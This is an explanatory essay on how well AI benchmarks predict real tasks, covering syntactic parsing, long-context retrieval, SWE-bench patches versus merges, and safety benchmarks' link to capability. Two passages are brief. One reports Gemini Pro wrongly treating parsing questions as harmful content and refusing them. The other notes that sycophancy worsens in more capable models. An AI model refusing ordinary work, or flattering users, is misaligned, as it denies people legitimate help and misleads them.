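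In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. *Linguistic Blind Spots of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which BERT's answers on this task did not depend on word order. The paper attributes the result to the datasets, where linguistically easy examples are very common. If that's right, the result reflects the task as much as BERT, because a model could represent who photographed whom even if the test doesn't require it.

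Researchers who control the training can run a cleaner version of this check. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on BBC news text with each sentence's parse written into it. "Drivers own phones" becomes "(S Drivers (VP own phones VP) S)", where S marks the sentence and VP the verb phrase, and the model learns to predict the brackets along with the words. The parses came from Kitaev and Klein's parser, whose scores are at the end of the table for section 23. For comparison, they trained one model on plain text and another on text with the same kinds of brackets in random places.

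They then tested the models on grammar and on two practical tasks. BLiMP, the grammar test, consists of pairs such as "The phones in the car are broken" and "The phones in the car is broken", and a model gets credit for giving the grammatical sentence the higher probability. XSum scores summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. These are the results for models with 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network:

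| Training text | BLiMP | XSum | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 70.8 | 22.0 | 66.7 |
| Words and correct brackets | 81.0 | 22.8 | 68.1 |
| Words and shuffled brackets | 67.8 | 21.6 | 68.1 |

Shuffling the brackets lowered scores by 13 points on grammar and a little over one point on summaries, but did not lower them on the questions. Correct brackets raised the BoolQ score by 1.4 points over plain text, but random brackets raised it just as much, so the gain probably had little to do with syntax. Syntax may have helped slightly with the summaries. Each row comes from a single pretrained model, so differences of about a point could be partly luck.

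### Training a model to parse first

Glavaš and Vulić (2021) ran the fullest "add more" test in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*. They trained pretrained models to parse, then checked whether this made the models better at tasks that require understanding.

They used dependency trees, which link words instead of bracketing phrases. Each word points to another word, its head, and the link carries a label such as "subject". The main word points to an artificial root. Universal Dependencies is a collection of treebanks that applies one such scheme to many languages. The two usual scores are the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words with the right head, and the labelled attachment score (LAS), which also requires the right label.

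The English experiment had four steps:

1. Take BERT or RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining on more text. Each converts a word in context into a vector, a list of numbers.
2. Attach a parsing head, a small layer that scores every possible link between words, and train the whole model on an English treebank of web text.
3. Replace the parsing head with a layer for the understanding task, and train the model on that task.
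4. Compare the result with a model that skipped the parsing stage.

The parsing head computes

score(i, j) = x_i W x_jᵀ + b

where x_i is the vector for word i, x_j is the vector for a candidate head, W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a learned constant. Each word takes the head with the highest score. For the inspector's sentence, the layer would compare "photographed" and "driver" as heads of "phone". Glavaš and Vulić kept the layer simple on purpose, so that most of the learning about syntax had to happen inside the pretrained model.

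In the parsing stage, RoBERTa reached 93.0 UAS and 90.5 LAS, about as good as the best parsers of the time. Learning to parse could have overwritten what the model had learned from ordinary text, hiding any benefit from parsing. A second version therefore froze the original weights during this stage and trained only small added modules, called adapters.

The understanding tasks were inference, paraphrase identification (deciding whether two sentences mean the same) and multiple-choice questions about social situations. The researchers also tested the inference models on HANS, where syntax should be most likely to help because the examples are designed to fool models that rely on overlapping words. For instance, "The driver beside the inspector smiled" does not imply "The inspector smiled", although the second sentence appears word for word inside the first.

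| Model | Parsing stage | Inference | Paraphrase | Social situations | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 84.1 | 92.4 | 60.7 | 53.3 |
| BERT | all weights | 84.4 | 91.9 | 58.8 | 56.7 |
| BERT | adapters only | 84.1 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 53.3 |
| RoBERTa | none | 88.4 | 94.7 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| RoBERTa | all weights | 87.7 | 94.9 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| RoBERTa | adapters only | 87.9 | 94.7 | 67.3 | 66.3 |

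Outside HANS, the largest gain in the table is 0.3 points, and BERT's score on questions about social situations fell by about two points. On HANS, BERT gained 3.4 points when the parsing stage trained all its weights. RoBERTa lost 2.9 points in the same condition, but its score without any trees was already 14 points above BERT's. Glavaš and Vulić suggest that RoBERTa had already learned, from its larger-scale pretraining, the syntactic knowledge that BERT got from the treebank.

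They also trained multilingual models on English examples of a task and then tested them in German, French, Turkish or Chinese. Here the parsing stage used a treebank of the test language. Some gains were larger, especially for multilingual BERT on commonsense questions, where the model chooses the more likely of two causes or results. XLM-R, which had been trained on much more text in each of these languages, had smaller and less consistent gains, and it got worse on the Turkish commonsense questions.

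A parsing stage also exposes the model to more sentences in the test language, so the researchers ran a control. They took the same treebank sentences, threw away the trees, and trained multilingual BERT to fill in hidden words. They did this for four cases in which parsing had helped:

| Test | No extra stage | Parsing | Same sentences, no trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, French | 86.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |
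| Paraphrase, Chinese | 76.4 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Commonsense, Turkish | 52.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 |
| Commonsense, Chinese | 61.2 | 65.4 | 63.2 |

On the Turkish questions, the text alone gave 4.4 of the 5.4 points. The Chinese commonsense questions were the only ones where the trees added at least two points to what the text gave. Without this control, someone could easily have reported the Turkish result as proof that syntax helps understanding.

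A lack of gains could mean either that syntax wasn't useful to the models or that they had already learned enough of it. Glavaš and Vulić looked for clues by comparing the models' internal vectors before and after training. Training on parsing changed BERT's upper layers about as much as training on inference did, but in a different way, so BERT had learned something from the treebank that wasn't what inference required. The lower layers hardly changed, which the researchers took as a sign that pretraining had already supplied the structural knowledge in those layers.

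Wang and colleagues' larger models show much the same pattern. In the 500-million-parameter model, correct brackets raised the BLiMP score by about 10 points and the XSum score by half a point, but lowered the BoolQ score by half a point. At a billion parameters, the researchers compared their best bracketed model with one whose training text contained meaningless pause symbols, which gave it about as much computation. The two averaged about the same on 11 practical tasks, but the bracketed model was better at grammar.

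### Models that cannot draw the tree

If understanding text requires parsing, a system that understands text should be able to produce a decent parse. This is easy to check with large language models, because one can ask them for a parse tree. *Better Benchmarking LLMs for Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing* (2025) tested 19 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families this way, on treebanks of English, French, German and Hindi. Zero-shot means that the models had no training for the task, although the prompt included one short parsed sentence to show the format.

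This study is useful for its baselines, which build a tree without looking at the words. One baseline attaches every word to the next and gets 34.4% of English heads right. Most of the models did no better. The best, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 39.7%, or 41.2% after a program repaired its malformed trees. In Hindi, attaching each word to the previous one gets 25.3%, and no model reached that. RoBERTa, a far smaller model, had scored 93.0% on an earlier release of the same English treebank after Glavaš and Vulić gave it a parsing head and trained it.

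The parsers of the 1990s show the opposite pattern, scoring well without understanding much, so parsing and understanding each seem possible without the other. But a low score may not show that a language model can't parse, because scores depend heavily on how the model is tested. *Linguistic Blind Spots of Large Language Models* asked models to label parts of *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the Penn Treebank. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 got an F1 of about 1 out of 100, and the researchers found from its answers that it had often misclassified the questions as harmful content.

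A fuller prompt gives very different results. In *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026) used a prompt that defined the task, listed the permitted relations and specified the output format. With no example parses, two open-weight models got about 75% of heads right on the English web treebank. The figures aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 ones, because the models and the treebank release differ and the later study leaves out punctuation. But Qwen2.5-72B, one of the two models, is about as large as the best Llama model and dates from the same year, so the prompt probably explains a good part of the difference.

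Tests of 2026 frontier models also show how much depends on examples. Abo Mokh, Adel and colleagues (2026), in *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank*, annotated 5,000 sentences in five city dialects and tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash on them, together with sentences in standard Arabic. Most of these trees were new, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. *AfriSUD* (2026) tested slightly older models on African languages. The scores below are all labelled attachment scores, and those for Arabic come from the development set:

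| Study | Model | No examples | With examples | Parser trained on treebanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abo Mokh and colleagues, Arabic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.0 | 85.1 | 88.9 |
| Abo Mokh and colleagues, Arabic | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.0 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| Afridi and colleagues, English | gpt-oss-120b | 64.7 | 72.4 | 88.0 |
| Afridi and colleagues, English | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.9 | 73.2 | 88.0 |
| *AfriSUD*, African languages | GPT-5.2 | 16.5 | 52.5 | – |

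Ten examples are too few to teach a model Arabic, but they can be enough to teach it a treebank's annotation conventions. In Universal Dependencies, "with" depends on "phone". The Arabic treebank treats prepositions as heads, so "phone" would depend on "with". A model that understands whose phone it is will still lose points until it learns which convention applies. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar jumps on another Arabic treebank, 24.0 points for GPT-5.2 and 16.9 for Gemini 3.

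Part of the gain on the dialects may come from models adapting the tree of a similar example. The material consists of travel phrases of about six words, and the examples were the training sentences worded most like the test sentence. The African results also suggest that examples can only help so much. Even the best model in that study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 59.2.

### Did models stop needing syntax, or learn it on their own?

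These results may mean that explicit syntax became unnecessary because language systems now reach the same target in another way. The systems improved enormously after their builders dropped the parser. Training models to parse helped them little more than training on the same text without trees. Models often gave the same answers when sentences were scrambled, and randomly placed brackets helped them with yes-or-no questions as much as correct ones did.

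The other reading is that models learned syntax on their own, and only the output format became obsolete. The inspector's sentence has the same words whoever has the phone, so a system that can represent both meanings must somehow encode how the words group together. More parsing practice doesn't help a model that already has this knowledge, just as grammar drills do little for a native speaker. This reading may also explain why RoBERTa did so much better than BERT on HANS without any trees, and why a few examples raise large models' parsing scores so much.

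The best-known evidence for implicit syntax comes from probing. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, describe a probe as a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some linguistic property. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning built a probe for whole trees. It looks for a single matrix B such that, for any two words i and j in a sentence,

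‖B(x_i − x_j)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

where x_i and x_j are BERT's vectors for the words and d(i, j) is the number of links between them in the dependency tree. If the inspector has the cracked phone, "phone" is one link from "photographed" and two from "driver". If the driver has it, the distances are the other way round. Hewitt and Manning found that such a matrix exists for BERT, so that its vectors contain enough information to reconstruct much of the tree, although not the direction or the labels of the links. BERT's developers had never given it a tree.

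The main criticism is that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. The probe also learns from a treebank, so some of its success may come from that training rather than from the model, though restricting the probe to one matrix limits how much it can learn. Glavaš and Vulić accept that BERT's internal structure resembles dependency trees, but they point to several studies in which BERT gave similar predictions for normal and scrambled sentences. To find out whether BERT uses the structure, an experimenter would have to change it, for example by editing the vectors so that "phone" is attached to the driver instead of the inspector, and see whether the answer to "Whose phone was cracked?" changes.

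Some small results suggest that today's chat models have implicit knowledge of syntax. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4o found only 12.4% of heads when asked for a full parse. Yet the earlier GPT-4 judged the attachment correctly in 19 of 20 sentences like the inspector's when the prompt pointed out which phrase to check, and in half of them when the prompt only asked it to criticise the parse. Language Log's *GPT-5 can parse headlines!* (2025) describes one case, in which GPT-5 drew both trees for "They cancelled the ceremony to honor Tom Hanks". The post asks whether GPT-5 uses such analyses when it answers questions, the same doubt critics raise about probes.

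Both readings are probably partly true. Many common tasks seem to need little syntax beyond which words tend to go together, but models also seem able to work out how words are grouped when the answer depends on it. Whether a system relies on syntax therefore depends partly on the task, so an evaluator has to run the tests on the task people care about.

The evaluator's next step depends on which reading is correct. If systems reach the target without syntax, we won't learn much about the target from any test of syntax, however well designed, and the evaluator should look for another measure. If models have absorbed syntax, section 23 is a poor test because it rewards knowledge of one treebank's notation, but a better test of the same skill could still be informative. The evaluator could ask in plain words whose phone was cracked, or who left after the inspector promised the driver to leave.

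A replacement benchmark with a better format still has to go through the same three tests as the original. BLiMP requires no trees, only a preference between two sentences, yet Wang and colleagues' models gained 10 points on it while their summaries and answers hardly changed.

### The same tests on long-context retrieval

A current case is long-context retrieval, the ability to find a relevant passage in a long input. In the standard test, called the needle in a haystack, the tester inserts a sentence such as "The best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich" into a long, unrelated text and then asks the model about it. Developers cite high scores as evidence that a model can work with long documents. Their reasoning resembles the pipeline argument, since a model must find the facts before it can reason about them.

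The "remove" test gives a clearer result for retrieval than it did for parsing, because a model has to retrieve information that is only in the document. If an answer depends on a clause on page 212 of a contract, and the model can't find the clause, it can only guess.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied the "add more" test and looked for dissociations in a well-designed study, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They used short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, along with a simple task of summing three variables from a list of fifty. They split each problem into the evidence and the question, and put thousands of words of unrelated essays between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted the retrieval as successful only if every character matched. Earlier studies had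 often measured retrieval on one task and reasoning on another, so nobody could rule out that the model had failed to find the facts.

Models can have the component skill of reciting a problem from a long input and still fail at the target task of solving it. With inputs of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy on these problems fell by 24.2%. Its accuracy fell further on the variable sums. At about 7,000 tokens, it had fallen by 59% from a baseline of 96%, while the recitation score had fallen by only 8%.

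The researchers then made retrieval as easy as they could. They replaced the essays with blank space, put the evidence directly before the question, and in another experiment let the model attend only to the evidence and the question. Performance still dropped, so something about long inputs other than the difficulty of retrieval must be holding the models back. One partial remedy was to have the model recite the evidence and then answer from the recitation in a new, short prompt. This improved GPT-4o's results on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, by up to 4%.

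The drops were uneven. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points in mathematics and none on the variable sums, while Gemini gained 6 points in mathematics. Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on general knowledge, but its reported figures for variable sums and for programming are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. These models are now old, so measuring the effect in the models of late 2026 would require rerunning the experiment.

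The needle test may not even measure retrieval very well. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compared models with different designs at short lengths, and all 24 configurations scored between 99.4% and 100% on a needle test with about 500 tokens. The linear models among them, whose compute per token doesn't grow with input length, did worse on another recall task at every length. The paper's explanation is that an artificial sentence stands out from the surrounding text, which gives a model a strong hint to remember it. A clause in a contract lacks that hint because it looks like the other clauses.

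Developers can also raise the score with a small change to the model. Models seem to find needles largely with retrieval heads, which *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes as the parts of the attention mechanism that copy the needle from the input into the answer. *SEAL* (2025) trained 1,024 adjustable numbers on 50 examples to rescale the influence of such parts in a 7-billion-parameter model, and recovered much of the lost performance on needle tests. Evaluators should therefore look for results on whole tasks before treating a higher needle score as progress with long documents.

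A low retrieval score is still informative, because a model that fails an easy needle test despite reasonable elicitation will probably fail at long documents too. A high score shows only that the model meets one requirement. For parsing, even low scores had stopped being informative, because a model could answer questions about a text and still produce a worse tree than a rule that didn't use the words at all.

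## Measuring how much of a gain reaches the target

Even when a system relies on a component, a better score on the component's benchmark may hardly change the target. The conversion rate is the amount by which the target score changes for each point gained on the proxy benchmark:

conversion rate = (T₂ − T₁) / (P₂ − P₁)

The rate at which a gain reaches the target is the change in the target score, T, divided by the change in the proxy score, P. If an engineer raises a parser's score from 80 to 84 and the score of the question-answering system built on it rises from 60 to 61, the rate is 0.25. In 2008 a group at the University of Tokyo estimated this rate for a real application. Magerman had found this kind of evidence lacking in 1995.

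### A quarter of a point per point

*Evaluating the Effects of Treebank Size in a Practical Application for Parsing* (Sagae, Miyao and colleagues, 2008) uses a program that searches biomedical abstracts for pairs of proteins that interact. The program should return IL-8 and CXCR1 from "IL-8 recognizes and activates CXCR1", but it should not return two proteins from a sentence that only gives their ratio in a patient's blood. It learned from about 9,000 labelled pairs in 225 abstracts, using the words around the two names and the path of grammatical links between them. In the example, the path runs from IL-8, the subject of "recognizes", to CXCR1, its object.

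To vary the quality of the parser, the researchers changed only the number of hand-parsed biomedical sentences it learned from:

| Training sentences | Parsing accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 72.5% |
| 1,000 | about 82.5% |
| 4,000 | about 84.3% |
| 8,000 | 85.6% |

They then reran the extraction program with each version of the parser. Each additional point of parsing accuracy raised the F-score on the protein pairs by roughly 0.25 points, so the full 13-point improvement in parsing raised it by a little over 3. Since the rest of the system stayed the same, the better parses are the obvious cause of the gain.

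If the line held, raising parsing accuracy from 85.6 to 90 would add another 4.4 × 0.25 = 1.1 points to the extraction F-score, but it may not hold. The best extraction score came with 4,000 training sentences, and scores beyond that varied slightly and inconsistently, so the last 1.3 points of parsing accuracy had no visible benefit. Conversion rates are generally hard to measure at the component's current score, where evaluators want them, because one more point there may change the target by less than the noise. The estimate therefore usually relies on older and worse versions of the component.

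A conversion rate is most useful for comparing ways to improve a system. With a tagger and a parser both trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the extraction program scored 55.2. Replacing only the tagger with one trained on biomedical text raised the score to 56.9. At 0.25 task points per point of parsing accuracy, that 1.7-point gain is equivalent to nearly 7 points of parsing accuracy, though some of it probably came through the parser, which uses the tags. With the new tagger in place, replacing the newspaper parser with a biomedical one raised the score only from just below 57 to just above it. Sagae and colleagues also found that labelling a few more protein pairs would probably help more than enlarging the treebank. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 parsed sentences had raised parsing accuracy by about 3 points and the task score by 0.8.

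### Different parsers, similar results

A team choosing a parser would rather compare existing parsers than retrain one many times. Miyao, Sætre and colleagues (2008), in *Task-oriented Evaluation of Syntactic Parsers and Their Representations*, did this on the same protein task with eight parsers of very different design. Seven of them came in two versions, one trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and one retrained with biomedical sentences. These are the F-scores when every parser's output was in the same dependency format:

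| Parser | Newspaper training | Biomedical retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None, surrounding words only | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| MST | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| KSDEP | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Charniak (2000) | 55.2 | 56.8 |
| Charniak and Johnson (2005) | 56.1 | 56.6 |
| Berkeley | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| Stanford | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Enju | 55.0 | 56.7 |

Using any parser added at least 3.4 points, while the choice among newspaper-trained parsers changed the score by at most 1.6. Retraining KSDEP, which has the same basic design as the parser in the treebank-size study, added 3.1 points, although the retrained version also got a biomedical tagger. For most of the others, retraining added between 1 and 2 points. Parsing clearly helped, but a biologist could learn very little from a ranking of the leading parsers about which one to install. Speed might well have decided the choice, since KSDEP parsed the whole collection in 136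 seconds and Charniak and Johnson's parser took 2,806.

The output format also mattered. Five of the newspaper-trained parsers could produce Penn Treebank-style trees, the kind that researchers scored on section 23, and in that form they reached only 52.0 to 53.7. Converting the trees into links between words added 0.8 to 4.0 points without any improvement in the parsing. Miyao and colleagues allow that a program that read the trees differently might have made better use of them.

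### Seventeen parsers and three applications

Ten years later, *The 2018 Shared Task on Extrinsic Parser Evaluation* (Fares, Oepen and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of score on a larger scale. Teams that had entered a parsing competition also ran their parsers on text for three applications. One extracted biological events, another identified which words a negation such as "not" applies to, and the third identified opinions and the people who hold them. The organisers retrained each application for each of 17 parsers, so that no parser scored lower because an application had been tuned to a different one.

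For nine parsers, they were confident that the same software had produced both sets of results. They calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the parsers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. MLAS, in the table below, is a stricter version of the labelled attachment score (LAS) that also covers part-of-speech tags and grammatical features such as tense.

| Application | Correlation with LAS | Correlation with MLAS |
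|---|---|---|
| Event extraction | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Negation | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Opinion analysis | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Average rank over all three | 0.67 | 0.88 |

This was fairly good news for parsing scores, and the organisers welcomed it. But with nine parsers, a correlation of 0.67 falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the average includes negation, where there was no connection at all. Parsers that did well on event extraction tended to do worse on negation, with a correlation of −0.41. Uppsala's parser gave the best opinion analysis of all the official entries but the worst results on negation, probably in part because it didn't produce the detailed part-of-speech tags that the negation program favoured.

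The University of Melbourne's team got the highest average score, 59.1, with an entry outside the competition. It had accidentally trained its parser on extra material, including a biomedical treebank. The official winner scored 56.2. Melbourne's parser had come only tenth on LAS in the English part of the parsing competition.

### Why a correlation fades among the leaders

In the published scores from 2018, the ordinary correlation between LAS and the average application score is 0.83 across 12 of the 17 entries. Among the seven of those parsers with a LAS above 81, it is −0.24, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with so few systems. The other five entries were unsuitable for this comparison. Four were not comparable across the two competitions, and ArmParser got an inflated negation score because it split sentences into short pieces, which made the answers easier.

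A correlation depends on how widely the systems are spread as well as on how strongly one score affects the other. Suppose each parsing point really is worth 0.25 points on the task, and that everything else about a system moves its task score up or down by about 0.5. If the parsers' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, parsing accounts for a standard deviation of 1 point on the task, twice the noise:

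r = 1 / √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89

Among the leaders the standard deviation might be half a point, so parsing accounts for only 0.125 on the task:

r = 0.125 / √(0.125² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.24

The conversion rate is the same in both calculations, so a correlation that disappears near the top is weak evidence that the component has stopped mattering. But buyers can no longer use the benchmark to predict which of the leading systems will do best. The reverse mistake is to cite a correlation of 0.9, which comes mainly from including some very weak systems, as a reason to prefer a model that is one point ahead.

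### From passing the tests to getting the code merged

Software development has a similar gap between a convenient score and the result people want. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a set of code changes, called a patch, and an automated grader tests it. In practice, a developer submits such changes as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. They also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything else.

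METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI agents, first studied this on a small set of larger tasks. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of issues, plus or minus 19 percentage points. Staff then reviewed 15 pull requests by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes.

The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is a stronger study. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. Because review decisions vary this much, METR expressed each model's result as a percentage of the human figure. On that scale, the automated grader's scores were still 24 points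 higher than the maintainers', and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would have failed review.

The size of the gap doesn't show how much of a benchmark gain carries over to the merge score. If the maintainers' merge score is always 24 points below the grader's benchmark score, a benchmark gain from 60 to 70 raises the merge score from 36 to 46, and the whole gain carries over. If the merge score is always half the benchmark score, the same gain raises it only from 30 to 35. Telling these cases apart requires comparing how fast the two scores rise. METR estimated that the merge score was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When the researchers kept only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1. They call this weak evidence, and it is compatible with the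 whole gain carrying over or with much less.

Comparing individual models suggests that the rate depends on which failures a new model fixes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of patches passing the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed, because many of the newly passing patches had poor code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number passing rose only from 60 to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. A single rate for the whole period would not describe either step well.

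All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and each had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot write mergeable code, and expects better prompting to remove many of the problems. Reports from actual use are more favourable. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 pull requests by agents on GitHub between May and July 2025. Projects merged about 80% of them. But developers had chosen the agents' tasks and often corrected the code before merging it. In most cases a single developer handled the whole request. The 80% is the success rate of a person and an agent working together on selected tasks, while METR's figure is closer to that of an agent working alone on a fixed list.

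### From more code to more software

Merged code is itself only a step towards software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task on their own. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, which avoids using people who might have been quietly using AI as the comparison. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three:

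| Measure | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so each percentage point increase in commits corresponded to about a sixth of a point increase in releases. The rate would be far lower if it were calculated from lines of code instead of commits. Readers need to know both measures to interpret a conversion rate, because choosing an earlier or later measure can change the rate many times over.

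The economists explain the pattern by bottlenecks. People still have to review the code and prepare the release, and more code cannot fully replace that work. Their model combines the two with a formula in which an "elasticity of substitution" says how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25. (The figure has nothing to do with the 0.25 from the protein study.) Giving the inputs equal weights, for illustration, one stage of the process looks like this:

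Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the incoming code, H is human effort and Y is the output, and all three start at 1. The elasticity is 0.25, so the exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. Unlimited code raises it only to 1.26, because human effort then limits output. The losses add up over several such stages. The same reasoning applies to improving a parser in a pipeline whose other parts don't change.

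Part of the decline may have other causes. Agents may split the same work into more commits or write longer code for the same function, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly. They also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new applications had risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any of them. The extra applications could be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

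A second study found a similar pattern inside companies. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises research at Harvard by Fiona Chen and James Stratton on more than 700 software firms, with data up to March 2026. After the firms introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30% and commits by 20%, but the rate at which teams completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly. The average wait for a merge grew by 49%. The increases in code were much smaller than those on GitHub, perhaps because firms adopt tools less wholeheartedly than individuals who choose the tools themselves.

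### When every score rises together

The protein study could attribute its gain to the parser because only the parser changed. Most evidence about current AI benchmarks comes from comparing finished models, which differ in many ways at once. A model with more training and better data tends to be better at arithmetic, coding, translation and law alike. This general capability can produce a high correlation between two tests even if neither tested skill contributes to the other.

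The 2018 parser results contain a hint of this. A parser's accuracy on broad part-of-speech tags correlated at 0.88 with its average rank on the applications, compared with 0.67 for LAS, although most of the applications' final configurations did not use those tags. Perhaps the teams that tagged well also did other things well.

One way to check is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two scores are related after removing what a third one predicts about each. For a proxy P, a target T and a measure of general capability G, it is

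r(P,T | G) = (r_PT − r_PG × r_TG) / √((1 − r_PG²)(1 − r_TG²))

Take an invented example. An evaluator asks 30 language models in plain words who had the cracked phone in sentences like the inspector's, and also has them answer questions about contracts. The two scores have a correlation of 0.90, and a press release might say that grammatical skill drives contract analysis. The evaluator then takes each model's average on a range of unrelated benchmarks as its general capability. This average correlates at 0.95 with the phone test and at 0.93 with the contract test:

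r(P,T | G) = (0.90 − 0.95 × 0.93) / √((1 − 0.95²)(1 − 0.93²)) = 0.0165 / 0.1148 ≈ 0.14

So we would expect almost all of the 0.90 from general capability alone. With only 30 models, the remaining 0.14 could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.5.

The partial correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the first correlation. It would have been 0.32 had the first correlation been 0.92 instead of 0.90, and slightly negative at 0.88. Controlling for a noisy measure of general capability removes too little of its effect, which usually leaves the partial correlation too high. But if working out how words group together is part of what makes a model generally capable, controlling for general capability also removes some of the real effect of grammar and can make the partial correlation too low. A low partial correlation therefore shows that the comparison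 of models contains little evidence of a specific link, but the link may still exist. Finding it requires changing the skill in one model and leaving the rest alone, as Glavaš and Vulić did with their parsing stage and its text-only control.

### Safety benchmarks and the common factor

The best-known warning about this problem, *Safetywashing* (2024), compared AI models' results on safety benchmarks with a "capabilities score" derived from ordinary capability tests, and with the amount of computing used to train the models. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety research, which is the practice the title refers to.

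The areas differed a good deal:

| Relation to general capability | Areas |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Alignment, scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks that are hard for people to check), truthfulness, robustness to fixed sets of adversarial inputs |
| Fairly weak | Bias, robustness to attacks that adapt to the model, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) |
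| Negative | Sycophancy, the risk of helping to build weapons |

These findings describe the models and benchmarks of 2024, and later training methods may have changed some of them. The correlation undermines the claim that a particular safety technique caused an improvement, but if larger models give fewer false answers, users benefit whatever the cause. In the areas in the last row, more capable models tended to do worse, so developers can't count on general progress to improve results there. *Safetywashing* also concludes that "alignment theory" has been a counterproductive guide for safety research, but that is a judgement about research strategy, which correlations between benchmarks can't settle.

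Later work has tried to separate the common factor from specific abilities more carefully. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. Correlations ranged from 0.11, between judging statements about sport and solving puzzles about liars, to 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list. When Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's size predicted, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation, but a moderate link remains.

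His structured capabilities model builds size into the analysis in two steps:

capability_k = w_k × log(n) + ε_k

score_i = Σ_k L_ik × capability_k + e_i

Here n is the number of parameters in a language model, and w_k is how strongly size contributes to capability k. ε_k is how far the model's capability k is above or below what its size predicts. L_ik is how much task i draws on capability k, and e_i is the error in the test. Ordinary factor analysis, which psychologists use on people, leaves out the first line. When applied to language models, it tends to find one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects size.

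Kearns chose five capabilities. His model beat ordinary factor analysis on statistics that weigh fit against the number of assumptions, though it was slightly worse on some measures of fit alone. He also held out one task at a time, fitted the link to that task on the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%. This is a sensible test because simple correlations fail among the top models, and his model predicted their scores better than the existing method did. But parameter count is an imperfect stand-in for general capability, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in their training. He also predicted only scores on other multiple-choice tests, which are very different from producing code that gets merged.

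### In favour of a strong common factor

The common factor can be an advantage for predicting results. Kearns compared his method with "observational scaling laws", which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which depends on this factor. That method condenses many benchmark scores into a few numbers per model and uses them to predict results on new tasks. If most abilities rise together, a lab can run a few cheap tests and get a reasonable forecast for many expensive ones.

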